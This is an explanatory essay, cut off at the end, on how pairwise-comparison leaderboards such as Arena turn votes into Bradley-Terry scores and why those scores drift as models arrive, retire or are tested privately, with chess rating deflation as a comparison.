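# Keeping pairwise-comparison capability scores comparable as the model pool changes

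## How pairwise comparisons become scores, and what the scores leave undetermined

Researchers and developers often score AI models by pairwise comparison. Two models answer the same prompt, a judge picks the better answer, and a statistical procedure turns many such verdicts into one number per model. The best-known scoreboard of this kind is Arena, a public website that the research group LMSYS started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and that was called LMArena for a while. Its ratings look like chess ratings, and readers tend to treat them the same way, as if a given rating meant the same strength from one year to the next.

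A score of 1400 may not mean the same thing at different times, because a model's score can change even when the model apparently does not. In spring 2025, a DeepLearning.AI news item, *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, listed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental first with 1437, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 1406 and xAI's Grok 3 Preview with 1402. The GPT-4o in that ranking was the version of 26 March 2025. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* gave the same version 1440, 34 points more, although as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the model itself had not changed. In autumn 2026 the strongest models on Arena's text board score about 1506, so a 1400, which was close to the top in spring 2025, is now about 100 points below the lead. The top score has risen by about 70 points, but that rise may not reflect only improvement in the models.

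### From single games to one joint fit

Chatbot Arena began with the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every player carries a rating R, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. Player A's expected score against player B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the game, A's rating changes to

R_A + K(S_A − E_A),

where S_A is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, and K is a constant that controls how fast ratings move. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. A copy of the platform's early code on Hugging Face uses K = 4 and starts every model at 1000. With those settings, a win between two equally rated models moves 2 points from the loser to the winner. A favourite with a 400-point lead gains only 0.36 points by winning and loses 3.64 by losing.

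Since one side's gain is the other side's loss, the total never changes, and the average rating of the pool (the set of models under comparison at a given time) stays at the starting value. For example, the first leaderboard, published in *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), used about 4,700 votes to rate nine models, from 1169 for Vicuna-13B down to 858 for a model from Stability AI. The nine ratings average 999, which reflects the chosen starting value and does not measure how good chatbots were in May 2023.

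Elo suits players who improve and decline, because recent games count for more than old ones. For language models this turned out to be a nuisance. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023, the ratings varied considerably under the online algorithm, and the team resorted to shuffling the games into 1,000 different orders and combining the results. The update points to two ways in which models differ from chess players: the platform holds the complete record of every battle, and most models do not change. If strengths are fixed, the order of the games should not matter at all. So the platform switched to the Bradley-Terry model, in which each model i has one fixed strength θ_i and

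P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

The fit picks the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. With y = 1 when i wins a battle and y = 0 when j wins it, this means maximising the log-likelihood

Σ [ y log P(i beats j) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(i beats j)) ]

over all battles at once. Setting the derivative for θ_i to zero gives a condition with a plain meaning: the number of wins that the fitted strengths predict for model i, over all the opponents it met, must equal the number it actually had. A single battle contributes y − P(i beats j) to that derivative, which is Elo's S − E again. Elo therefore takes one small uphill step per game on the same likelihood, and the Bradley-Terry fit goes straight to the top. A technical note by Arena describes the online version as one that "never converges", which is a virtue when strengths drift and a defect when they don't.

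To get numbers in the familiar range, leaderboards convert the strengths with

R = c + (400/ln 10) θ,

so one unit of θ is about 174 points. The constant c is free. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, use 1500, while Arena's note adds 1000 and calls the conversion "purely cosmetic". (The note multiplies by a plain 400. The early code supplies the missing ln 10 elsewhere; without it, a 400-point lead would mean a 73% win rate.) Whatever the value of c, a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, a lead of 400 points means 91%, or odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means 99%. Small leads mean very little. On 22 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's creative-writing board by 4 points, which amounts to winning 50.6% of the time.

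Because the scores assume that each model's strength is fixed, LMSYS also had to stop pooling votes for different versions of one product. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that implies the older model would win 57% of their battles. But the June version had replaced the March version on the platform, so their votes came from different periods. LMSYS offered three possible explanations for the gap: the users or their prompts had changed over the summer, the old version had never faced the newer models, or people really did prefer it. To test these explanations, the team put the March version back online. After 1,000 new votes, including direct battles between the two versions, its win rates held up.

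### What a vote is and how it enters the fit

A visitor to Arena types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can vote at once or continue the conversation first, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes don't count if the voter already knows the names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, with 77% of the conversations in English. The creative-writing leaderboard alone now uses 1.5 million votes and covers 425 models.

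The platform has favoured pairs of models with close scores, whose order is harder to settle, and it samples new and leading models more often. To correct for this uneven sampling, the fit weights each battle by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair, so that the scores estimate what uniform sampling would have produced. Critics dispute how well the sampling and the private testing of unreleased models work in practice.

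Voters who cannot decide between two answers can also choose "tie" or "both are bad". The Bradley-Terry formula does not cover either outcome, so the platform counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. The early code does this by entering every battle twice, so a decisive battle becomes two wins for the same model and a tie becomes one win for each. It also treats "both are bad" as a tie, which discards the only judgement voters can give on how good the answers are, apart from which is better.

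The rule for ties can change the scores considerably. Suppose two models meet 100 times, with 50 wins for A, 20 for B and 30 ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives A a score of 65% and a lead of 108 points. Dropping the ties gives A 50 wins out of 70 and a lead of 159. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, discuss two older statistical models that give ties a probability of their own. In Rao and Kupper's model, a judge calls a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold, which gives A a lead of 120 points. Davidson's model also makes ties more likely when the two strengths are closer, but it uses a different formula and gives a lead of 159. Both models fit Arena's votes poorly when they use a single tie parameter for all pairs. Ameli and colleagues found errors of more than 10% on tie outcomes,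 and removed nearly all of that error by letting the parameter vary from pair to pair.

Arena's scoring method has become more elaborate since 2023. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model now needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Arena-Rank, LMArena's public code for computing the leaderboards, fits either a basic Bradley-Terry model or one with extra terms for an answer's style, such as its length. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2025 Arena adopted a new reweighting scheme for models with few battles and replaced repeated resampling with a formula for confidence intervals. It also records that battles against retired models stay in the fit because they still carry information about the remaining models.

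In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation, so Arena added a correction for each bias. The votes include no ties because Arena discards battles that the user skips. When a tie is counted as half a win for each model, fewer ties should widen the gaps between scores, other things being equal.

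Each of these changes seems sensible to me, and most of them probably improved the current ranking. But because of them, a score from 2024 and a score from 2026 come from different procedures, regardless of which models are being scored.

### The origin

Adding the same constant a to every fitted strength leaves the differences between them unchanged, because (θ_i + a) − (θ_j + a) = θ_i − θ_j. Every predicted win rate therefore stays the same, and so does the likelihood. The original and shifted strengths can't be distinguished by collecting more votes, so someone has to choose the scale's zero by convention.

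People have fixed the origin of the scale in different ways. Chiang and colleagues set the first model's strength to zero, while Ameli and colleagues make the strengths average zero. The platform's early code shifts all the scores so that LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, scores exactly 800 if it is in the data. LLaMA-13B had scored 932 on the first leaderboard, and votes did not cause the change to 800.

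Sometimes the fitting software sets the origin implicitly. Many fits subtract a small penalty on large strengths, λΣθ², from the log-likelihood to keep the solution stable and unique. Adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change the likelihood, but the penalty is smallest when the strengths average zero, so the penalised fit sets the pool's average score to c. The origin then depends on which models are in the data. A model's printed score can fall because better models joined, even if it wins just as often against each of its existing opponents.

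Gemini 2.5 Pro's published scores show how much the convention can matter. The documentation of LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes a sample fit to publicly released votes, in which the model scores 1124. It scored 1451 on the live board in October 2025, and Google had earlier advertised 1470 for the preview version that was about to become the stable release. Arena's changelog gives no rule for setting the origin of the live text board's scores. The company does address the problem in its Agent Arena. An announcement of 18 November, reproduced in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), ties Agent Arena scores to a set of established models so that a score "doesn't drop just because the field average changes". However, Agent Arena measures signals from working sessions, such as user approval and failed commands, rather than pairwise votes.

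### The unit

Fixing the origin would not be enough, because the difference in capability that a point represents can also change. This is harder to see because a 400-point lead always means odds of 10 to 1, by definition, even when a model has to be better by a different amount to reach those odds.

Imagine that each answer has a quality μ and that the voter perceives it with some error, whose typical size is s. Then

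P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(μ_i − μ_j)/s)).

The votes determine only the ratio (μ_i − μ_j)/s, so doubling both s and all the qualities leaves every win rate unchanged. Ameli and colleagues identify this symmetry in their more general model, where it makes the fit unstable until they add a constraint. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by setting s to 1, which means it measures quality in units of noise. This noise includes careless voting, differences of taste, luck in the models' answers, and prompts so easy that the choice between two good replies is nearly arbitrary.

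Suppose that one vote in five becomes a coin flip while the models stay the same. A pair that used to split 91 to 9 now splits about 83 to 17, and its gap shrinks from 400 points to 272. A gap of 100 points shrinks to 79. A gap of 800 shrinks to 367, because with that many coin flips no model can win more than 90% of the time. No single conversion factor would restore the old gaps, because they shrink by different proportions.

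Kargi and Salinas measured something similar with AI judges instead of people. They had eight AI judges each assess about 25,000 battles among 55 models from the platform, fitted Bradley-Terry scores to each judge's verdicts, and compared the results with scores from human votes. The judges mostly got the order right, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but their scores were off by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. Every judge tended to stretch the scale, placing weak models too low and strong models too high. They trace this to the coding of verdicts, which gives a narrow win the same weight as a decisive one. When they replaced each hard verdict with a probability based on how far apart the judge had scored the two answers, the average error fell to 17.9 points.

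In that experiment, the stretching was visible because the human scores served as a reference. A leaderboard whose mix of voters or prompts changes over the years has no such reference unless someone builds one.

### Why every model needs a path to every other

Everything so far assumes that the battles link all the models together. The models can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each model and a line between any two that have met. If the graph splits into two groups with no line between them, adding a constant to every strength in one group changes no prediction about the battles that took place. Each group then has its own zero point, and the offset between the two is unknown. Ameli and colleagues therefore assume a connected graph.

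The software gives no warning when two groups of models have never been compared with each other. A penalised fit still returns a score for every model, by giving each group the same average. If the chatbots of 2023 formed one group and those of 2026 the other, the two generations would come out equally strong on average. A related problem affects a model that has won all its battles. The likelihood keeps rising as the model's estimated strength increases, so it has no finite score unless the fit is penalised, and then the score depends on the size of the penalty.

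Arena's data do not split this way, because old and new models have overlapped all along. But a model that left in 2023 never met a model that arrived in 2026, so the gap between them can only be estimated through chains of intermediate models, in which the old model met a second, the second met a third, and so on. Each link adds sampling error. A thousand near-even battles leave a standard error of about 11 points on the gap between two models, and a single chain of four such links would leave 22. Arena has many parallel chains, which reduces this error. The estimate also assumes that each intermediate model was equally strong in its battles with the models on either side of it in the chain, and collecting more votes does not make that assumption more likely to hold.

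### Same order, same gaps, same level

Someone who puts scores from two periods side by side could be making any of three claims, and they need different things.

The weakest claim is that the models are in the same order. Shifting the origin or stretching the unit doesn't change the order, which is why the AI judges could rank models well while getting the distances between them wrong. Sampling error can still affect the order, so Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's rank.

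A stronger claim is that gaps are comparable over time, so that a 50-point lead in the past was as large as a 50-point lead is now. This requires the scale's unit to stay the same, but its origin can be set anywhere.

The claim about level is that a model that scored 1400 in the past was as capable as a model that scores 1400 now. This claim requires both scores to have the same origin and unit.

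The sample fit and the live board from 2025 show that two sets of scores can agree on order but differ in the gaps between models and in level. Both rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above the March snapshot of GPT-4o, but the lead is 46 points in the sample fit and 11 on the live board. The sampling error of the fit, roughly 10 points either way, is too small to explain that difference. The two used different sets of votes, and the sample fit made no adjustment for style. The levels, 1124 and 1451, differ by 327 points. A safety rule that takes effect at a fixed score depends on level, so it needs something besides the votes to keep the origin and the unit fixed.

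## How arriving, retired and selectively tested models move the scores

Suppose three models are spaced 100 points apart and a leaderboard sets their average to 1000, so they score 900, 1000 and 1100. Then a fourth model arrives that is 200 points better than the best of them and beats it in 76% of their battles. On the old scale the new model would score 1300 and the average would be 1075. To bring the average back to 1000, the fit subtracts 75 points from every score. The new model gets 1225, and the three older models drop to 825, 925 and 1025 even though they haven't changed and still beat each other exactly as often as before.

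Removing a model has the same kind of effect if the platform also drops the model's battles. Removing the weakest of these four models lowers the other three scores by a further 58 points, to 867, 967 and 1167.

In general, a new model that scores D points above the average of N existing models lowers each of their scores by D/(N + 1). On a board with hundreds of models, the shift from one arrival is too small to notice, but the shifts accumulate. If a board of 325 models adds 100 more, each 300 points above the old average, every older model's score falls by about 71 points.

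Some of Arena's published code gives the models an average score of 1000 without holding any model at a fixed score. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces a function from one of the platform's notebooks that multiplies each fitted strength by 400 and adds 1000. The function has no penalty on large strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength would fit the battles equally well. The average is 1000 because the optimiser starts with every strength at zero and each battle pushes one model up by as much as it pushes the other down, which keeps the sum of the strengths at zero.

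The cure is to pin one model. Choose a reference model r and publish

R_i = 1000 + (400/ln 10)(θ_i − θ_r).

A constant added to every strength cancels inside the bracket. With the middle model fixed at 1000, the older models in the example score 900, 1000 and 1100 both before and after the newcomer arrives, and the newcomer scores 1300. The platform did this early on by holding LLaMA-13B at 800. One drawback is that any error in the reference model's estimated strength shifts all the other scores together.

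The March 2025 version of GPT-4o rose from 1406 to 1440 by October of that year, probably not because of centring. The models that joined in between, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were mostly strong, and centring lowers older scores when strong models join. Something else must have more than offset that, possibly the new weighting of battles that Arena introduced in July.

### Points that players bring and take away

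Online Elo has a similar problem. The sum of ratings in the pool stays constant only while the same players remain in it, and players rarely leave with the rating they entered with.

If ten players each start at 1000 and one of them improves, wins 200 points from the others and retires, the remaining nine average 978, even though they play as well as before. This is rating deflation, where a given rating stands for more skill than it used to. If instead one of the ten is a beginner who loses 200 points to the others and quits, the remaining nine average 1022 and the ratings have inflated.

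The entry rating also affects other models' scores. A new model that starts at 1000 but already performs at a 1200 level will take about 200 points from its opponents as its rating rises. In the first months of Chatbot Arena, every new model started at 1000, so each strong arrival lowered the ratings of the models already there. The joint Bradley-Terry fit removes this effect because models no longer carry points from game to game, leaving only the choice of the scale's origin.

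### Chess as the long-run case

Chess ratings have been subject to these effects for half a century. Many players believe that top ratings have inflated, but game results alone can't show whether they have, because they only compare players with their contemporaries. Ken Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, uses a strong chess program as an independent check. It analyses positions from recorded games, and Regan measures how often players chose its preferred move, how much value their moves lost on average, and how often they made an error worth at least a quarter of a pawn. The same program can analyse old and new games, so he can compare players from different decades by the same standard.

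In *CSE702 Week 3*, a set of University at Buffalo course notes, Regan reports that ratings at the high end had been "remarkably stable" since the late 1970s. That work ran up to 2011–2015 and covered mainly Europe, where most recorded games take place. It found nothing like the 150 points of inflation commonly alleged.

Lower on the scale, ratings did drift. Regan's notes give several possible causes. Players leave with more points than they started with, rating updates may spread too slowly through the population, and events such as a pandemic can make ratings less accurate measures of skill. Errors in an isolated group are especially hard to detect. If everyone in one region is underrated by 200 points, their ratings still predict the results of their games against each other, so the error doesn't show until they play outsiders.

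In a report for FIDE, the international chess federation, the statistician Jeff Sonas argued that deflation had almost certainly reached the top 1,000 players, down to just below 2500. FIDE acted on 1 March 2024. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) lists a one-time increase for all players between 1000 and 2000, a new rating floor of 1400 and a new calculation of first ratings. According to Chess.com's *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players*, the increase was

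0.40 × (2000 − rating),

so a player at 1000 gained 400 points, one at 1500 gained 200, and one at 1950 gained 20.

This correction changed the gaps between ratings below 2000 as well as their level. Two players in that range who had been 100 points apart were now 60 apart, and the stronger player's expected score fell from 64% to 59%. Adding the same number to every rating would have preserved the expected scores, but it would also have raised the top players' ratings, which FIDE did not want to change.

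It is less clear whether the correction was right. Otto Milvang, a member of FIDE's Technical Commission, objected that it would not solve deflation and that ratings between 1400 and 1600 were highly unreliable. Regan applied the formula to games from 2010–2019 and checked how well a straight line fit the relationship between move quality and the new ratings. For the share of moves that matched the program's first choice, the line explained 99.1% of the variation, slightly more than under a milder correction of at most 300 points. For the average loss per move, scaled to the position, it explained 95.8%, down from 98.6% before any correction. Regan still backed the full 400 points, partly because there was no reliable way to test the pandemic years. The test also assumes that move quality should rise in a straight line with rating, which Regan treats as an open question. Regan's later notes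 at the University at Buffalo, on games from late 2024, after the correction, again show a good straight line for first-choice moves and a curve for average loss.

A one-time correction doesn't remove the cause, so FIDE also changed how newcomers enter. According to vladchess in *FIDE rating changes*, FIDE now calculates a player's first rating as if they had also drawn two games against opponents rated 1800. This keeps new players from starting underrated near the rating floor and then taking points from their opponents.

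FIDE's 400-point rule also favoured players who could pick their opponents. The rule treats any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400. With K = 10, a player who beats someone 800 points weaker gains 0.9 points under the rule and 0.1 under the plain formula. FIDE restored the rule for all games in March 2024 and, according to Chess.com's *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'*, withdrew it for the strongest players 18 months later.

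### Private testing and the choice of the best score

AI companies can choose which of their models to enter on Arena, though not which opponents those models face. Arena lets them test unreleased models under code names and see the scores before deciding which to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) focus their long critique, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, on this practice. Several of them work at Cohere, an AI company with models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of those models less often than competitors' models.

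"The Leaderboard Illusion" combined about 2 million Chatbot Arena battles covering 243 models from 42 providers. Published data leave out private models, so the study also used a script to collect 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and ask the anonymous models who had trained them. It counted 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before the release of Llama 4, along with ten from Google and seven from Amazon. These counts rely on the models' own answers, and another 14 models gave no usable answer.

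Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are identical. Every score contains some luck, and the highest score tends to belong to a lucky variant. Singh and colleagues work this out for near-even battles. After n votes, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. If σ is that error, the best of N identical variants will on average score about

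σ √(2 ln N)

above their true level. For 50 variants, this gives 17.7 points. The formula is an approximation that runs high for so few variants, and the exact expectation for the best of 50 normally distributed scores is 2.25σ, or 14 points.

LMArena's estimate of the effect of luck is close to its critics' figure. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at around +11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, using a simulation based on real Arena data.

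Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how much is gained by picking the best of several variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with an average score of 1200 and found that the best of 20 would score about 50 points above that average. An earlier version of their plot showed a gain of about 100 points, and their summary of findings still gives that figure for only ten variants, which is hard to reconcile with the 50. In its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the earlier plot used random numbers drawn from a bell curve, so the gain depended entirely on the width Singh and colleagues had chosen. The revised version simulates battles and fits Bradley-Terry scores to them, but the result still depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

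More fundamentally, Arena argues that choosing a better variant is not a bias, since a benchmark is supposed to help people find the best model. The formula used by its critics, Singh and colleagues, partly supports this. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula gives an expected gain of about 56 points for the best of 50 variants at 3,000 votes. True differences contribute a variance of 400 and luck contributes 40, so only about a tenth of the gain is luck. The rest reflects voters' real preference for the winning variant, and new votes will not remove it.

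That answer is good enough for choosing a chatbot but less satisfactory for comparing what two companies can build, because a company that tests 50 variants gets a large advantage over an equally capable company that tests one. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one this way. The winning variant may also lead because of qualities that please Arena's voters but have little to do with capability. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested a version of its Maverick model that differed from the one it released. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena wrote that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

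The size of the advantage depends on how much a company's variants differ. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of other companies' private models. Arena could, but its reply gave no figure for the spread. The only direct evidence comes from four Cohere models that Singh and colleagues submitted. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four models between them. Arena answered that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap. They do, since each extends about 20 points either way, and a 17-point gap is within ordinary noise. But this doesn't refute Singh and colleagues, because a company that keeps the higher score benefits even when the difference is noise. With errors of that size, choosing the higher-scoring of two identical copies gains about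 6 points on average.

The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues say an unstated policy benefited a few preferred companies, and they found no private models from academic labs. Arena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Some of those nine were part of Singh and colleagues' own experiment, and they say Cohere had tested none before it.

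Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought that Arena's first public replies missed the main point. Arena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison thought this practice hides the selection among variants, and that each top score should come with a note on how many variants the company tested and how they performed.

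Arena has since adopted a milder remedy. In its reply it promised to mark some scores as provisional, and in September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model it had first tested anonymously. The tag stays until the model has collected enough votes after its release. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a company submit multiple private variants, and Arena reports their results only to that company.

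New votes do reduce the effect of luck on a score, though perhaps more slowly than Arena's reply suggests. If luck in 3,000 early votes raises a score by 11 points and those votes remain in the fit, another 2,000 votes reduce the excess to about 7 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes 30,000 new votes.

### Unequal sampling

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others. The most frequently shown model from Google or OpenAI took part in about 34% of the battles the researchers collected on its busiest day, while the highest daily rate for a model from the small company Reka was 3.3%. These rates are rough because OpenAI's comes from only 100 battles, 34 of which included its model, and choosing each company's highest rate favors lucky results, but luck would not produce a tenfold difference.

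Arena explained the imbalance by saying that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. It disputed the original claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the board, because that figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public but whose licences are restrictive. With such models included, Arena put the open share at 40.9%. The revised paper also includes them and reports a share of 38.6% of the data, so little of that dispute remains.

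More battles make a model's score more precise but don't directly raise it. Ten times as many votes cut the error by a factor of about three. Arena's policy states that its reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however Arena samples the models. That holds as long as the Bradley-Terry model describes the battles correctly.

The indirect effect may matter more, because each battle also gives a company a prompt from a real user, and companies can train on those prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. Prompts also repeat, and 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much such data help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard,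 a set of 500 prompts from the platform, using GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, a gain of about 200 Elo points from the first to the last. Their accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed between 64% and 67%.

Arena replied that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not Chatbot Arena, and that the experiment provides no evidence about human votes. The 200 points can't be carried over to the live board. But the flat MMLU results suggest that practice on one platform's prompts can raise performance there without improving general ability much. The critics also had access to less Arena data than the largest companies did.

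Private variants also compete with public models for battles. Under the current policy, at least one model in every battle is public, and at least 20% of battles involve only public models.

### Retired models and thin connections

By April 2025, Arena's code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, with an average of ten or fewer battles each between early March and late April. They call the unannounced cases silent deprecation. Announced and unannounced retirements together removed about 88% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones. The unannounced retirements affected open models more, because Arena had formally retired a much larger share of the proprietary models.

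In the first of two simulations of how retirement can distort the scores, four models fight 2,000 battles on two kinds of task, and the mix shifts from the first kind to the second halfway through. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. If D retires at the halfway point, the scores don't reflect its strength on the second task, and the final ranking of all four models changes. The example shows that retirement can do harm when the prompts change, but the reversal between B and D is too extreme to indicate how much harm Arena's retirements did.

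The second simulation again runs 2,000 battles, between seven models with true ratings from 1000 to 1450. The fitted scores recover the true order when every pair can meet, but put the four weakest models in the wrong order when only certain pairs can. Singh and colleagues warn that retirements could split Arena's models into groups with no battles between them, but they don't show that this has happened. Arena keeps the battles of retired models in its fit, so retirement by itself removes no existing connection. But it prevents new connections through those models and removes models that could have served as fixed reference points.

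Arena accepted the complaint about secrecy. It promised to mark retired models clearly, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* announced a public list of them from 15 June 2025. The retirement criteria remain loose. Arena may retire a model because its series has a newer one, or because several providers offer cheaper and better models.

### Which distortions a fixed reference can remove

Pinning a model's score subtracts the same number from every score, so it removes any shift that all models share, whether it came from strong new models, dropped battles or a new constant in the code.

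Selective testing raises only some of the scores. In the four-model example from the beginning, with the middle one of the original three pinned at 1000, suppose the newcomer's developer tested 20 variants and released the best, which scores 1350 where a typical variant would score 1300. The scores are then 900, 1000, 1100 and 1350. Subtracting 50 points from every score would put the newcomer at 1300 but leave the other three 50 points too low. Only a separate correction for the newcomer would work, and its size depends on how many variants the developer tested and how much they differed, neither of which is recorded in the votes for the released model.

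FIDE's ratings were also distorted unevenly, but FIDE could correct them because the error appeared to depend on the rating itself. The error from private testing follows no such pattern. Two models may both score 1450 when one is the best of 27 variants and the other is the only one its developer ever submitted. Singh and colleagues therefore want Arena to publish the score of every variant it tests and to cap private testing, for example at three variants per provider at a time.

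Selective testing distorts comparisons over time most if it becomes more common. Suppose that companies tested one variant per release in 2023 and test 20 now, and that the best of 20 scores 50 points above a typical variant. The top leaderboard score would then rise by 50 points relative to the pinned model even if the typical variant had not improved, and this rise would look the same as progress.

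## Why the gap between two models depends on which others are compared

Pinning one model's score keeps scores comparable only if the gaps between models stay the same when the pool changes. Whether they do depends on how well the Bradley-Terry model describes the votes.

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model describes the battles perfectly, and A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. These rates are consistent because Bradley-Terry odds multiply along a chain, so 3 to 1 and another 3 to 1 make 9 to 1. A then leads C by 382 points, and with enough votes, any schedule that connects the two gives that figure. The schedule affects only the precision. After 1,000 battles between A and C alone, the standard error of the gap is about 18 points. Adding 1,000 battles between A and B and another 1,000 between B and C cuts it to 13 without changing the expected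 gap.

*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) proves a general version of this. The estimates approach the true strengths under a wide range of schedules, and the error in the gap between two models depends on the "effective resistance" between them, a quantity from electrical circuits. Each pair that has met acts as a resistor, and more battles mean less resistance. The squared standard errors in the example combine as resistances do.

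### A gap that moves

A could easily beat C only 75% of the time, the same split as in the other two pairs. For example, if half of all prompts are so easy that voters choose at random, and the stronger model always wins on the other half, every pair splits 75 to 25. A is still clearly the best and C the worst, but no set of three scores reproduces these win rates.

The fit still returns scores, and the rule that fitted wins must equal observed wins determines them. Suppose all pairs meet equally often. B wins half its battles, so it sits midway between the others, and the strengths are x, 0 and −x. A wins 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 battles per round, so x must satisfy

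1/(1 + e^(−x)) + 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) = 1.5.

The solution is x = 0.756, so the gap between A and C is 2x, or 263 points. The fit predicts that A beats B 68% of the time and beats C 82% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but they add up to the right number of wins.

Without B, the fit only has to match A's 75% against C, which takes 191 points. If A and C never meet, it has to match 75% on each side of B, and the two gaps of 191 add up to 382. Other schedules fall in between:

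| How often A meets C, relative to each of the other pairs | Gap between A and C | Predicted win rate of A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Only A and C play | 191 | 75% |
| Four times as often | 215 | 78% |
| Equally often | 263 | 82% |
| A quarter as often | 329 | 87% |
| Never | 382 | 90% |

Pinning C's score at 1000 doesn't stop the gap between A and C from changing. A scores 1191 before B is added and 1263 afterwards, although A and C haven't changed and still split their battles 75 to 25.

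### The best approximation to the battles played

The example follows from a general condition, which Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, derive. Let P_ij be the true rate at which model i beats model j, q_ij the share of all battles between them, and σ the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. With unlimited data, the fitted strengths satisfy, for every model i,

Σ_j q_ij [P_ij − σ(θ_i − θ_j)] = 0.

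If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the true strengths predict every pair's win rate correctly, so the schedule q_ij does not affect the result. If the model is wrong, some predicted win rates are too high or too low, and the fit only makes the sum of these errors, weighted by q_ij, equal zero. Different weights therefore lead to different strengths. The fit is then the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the real win rates, with the most weight on the pairs that met most often.

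Arena's definition of its score allows for this. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil define the strengths as those that best predict votes under a given distribution of battles, and say that the estimate converges to the true strengths "when such a θ∗ exists". Arena's reweighting can correct for some pairs meeting more often than others, as long as every pair has met. But it imitates a uniform schedule over the models in the pool, so the scores still depend on which models those are. In the example, the gaps of 191 and 263 both come from uniform schedules. Educational testing has a related requirement for the link between two tests, called population invariance.

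The order of the models can change too. Suppose X beats Y 52% of the time and leads by 14 points. Then Z joins the pool, and X beats it 60% of the time while Y beats it 70% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, Y now has more total wins than X, and the fit puts Y 14 points ahead. Tang and colleagues prove that under uniform matchmaking the Bradley-Terry order always matches the order of average win rates, so adding a model can swap two others if the lower-ranked one beats it more often.

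Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, connect this to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for each rival a voter ranks below them. Under that rule, adding a losing candidate can change the winner. They tested the effect on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models by adding up to ten copies of an existing model along with its battles. Other models moved by up to 15 places, though more often by one to seven. Newly released models should usually shift rankings less, because the researchers chose, for each target, the model whose copies helped it most. The set also averages only about 70 votes per pair, so each win rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and copying a model's battles repeats that sampling error.

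An uneven schedule can cause much larger errors. In an example by Tang and colleagues, player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else, but the two never meet. Player 2 beats player 4 in 70% of games, players 4 and 5 are almost even, and player 3 beats player 5 in 99%. The fit multiplies the odds along this chain and puts player 3 about 640 points ahead of player 2. The comparison graph is connected, so it passes the usual check. More games between the same pairs would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

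### How badly real votes fit

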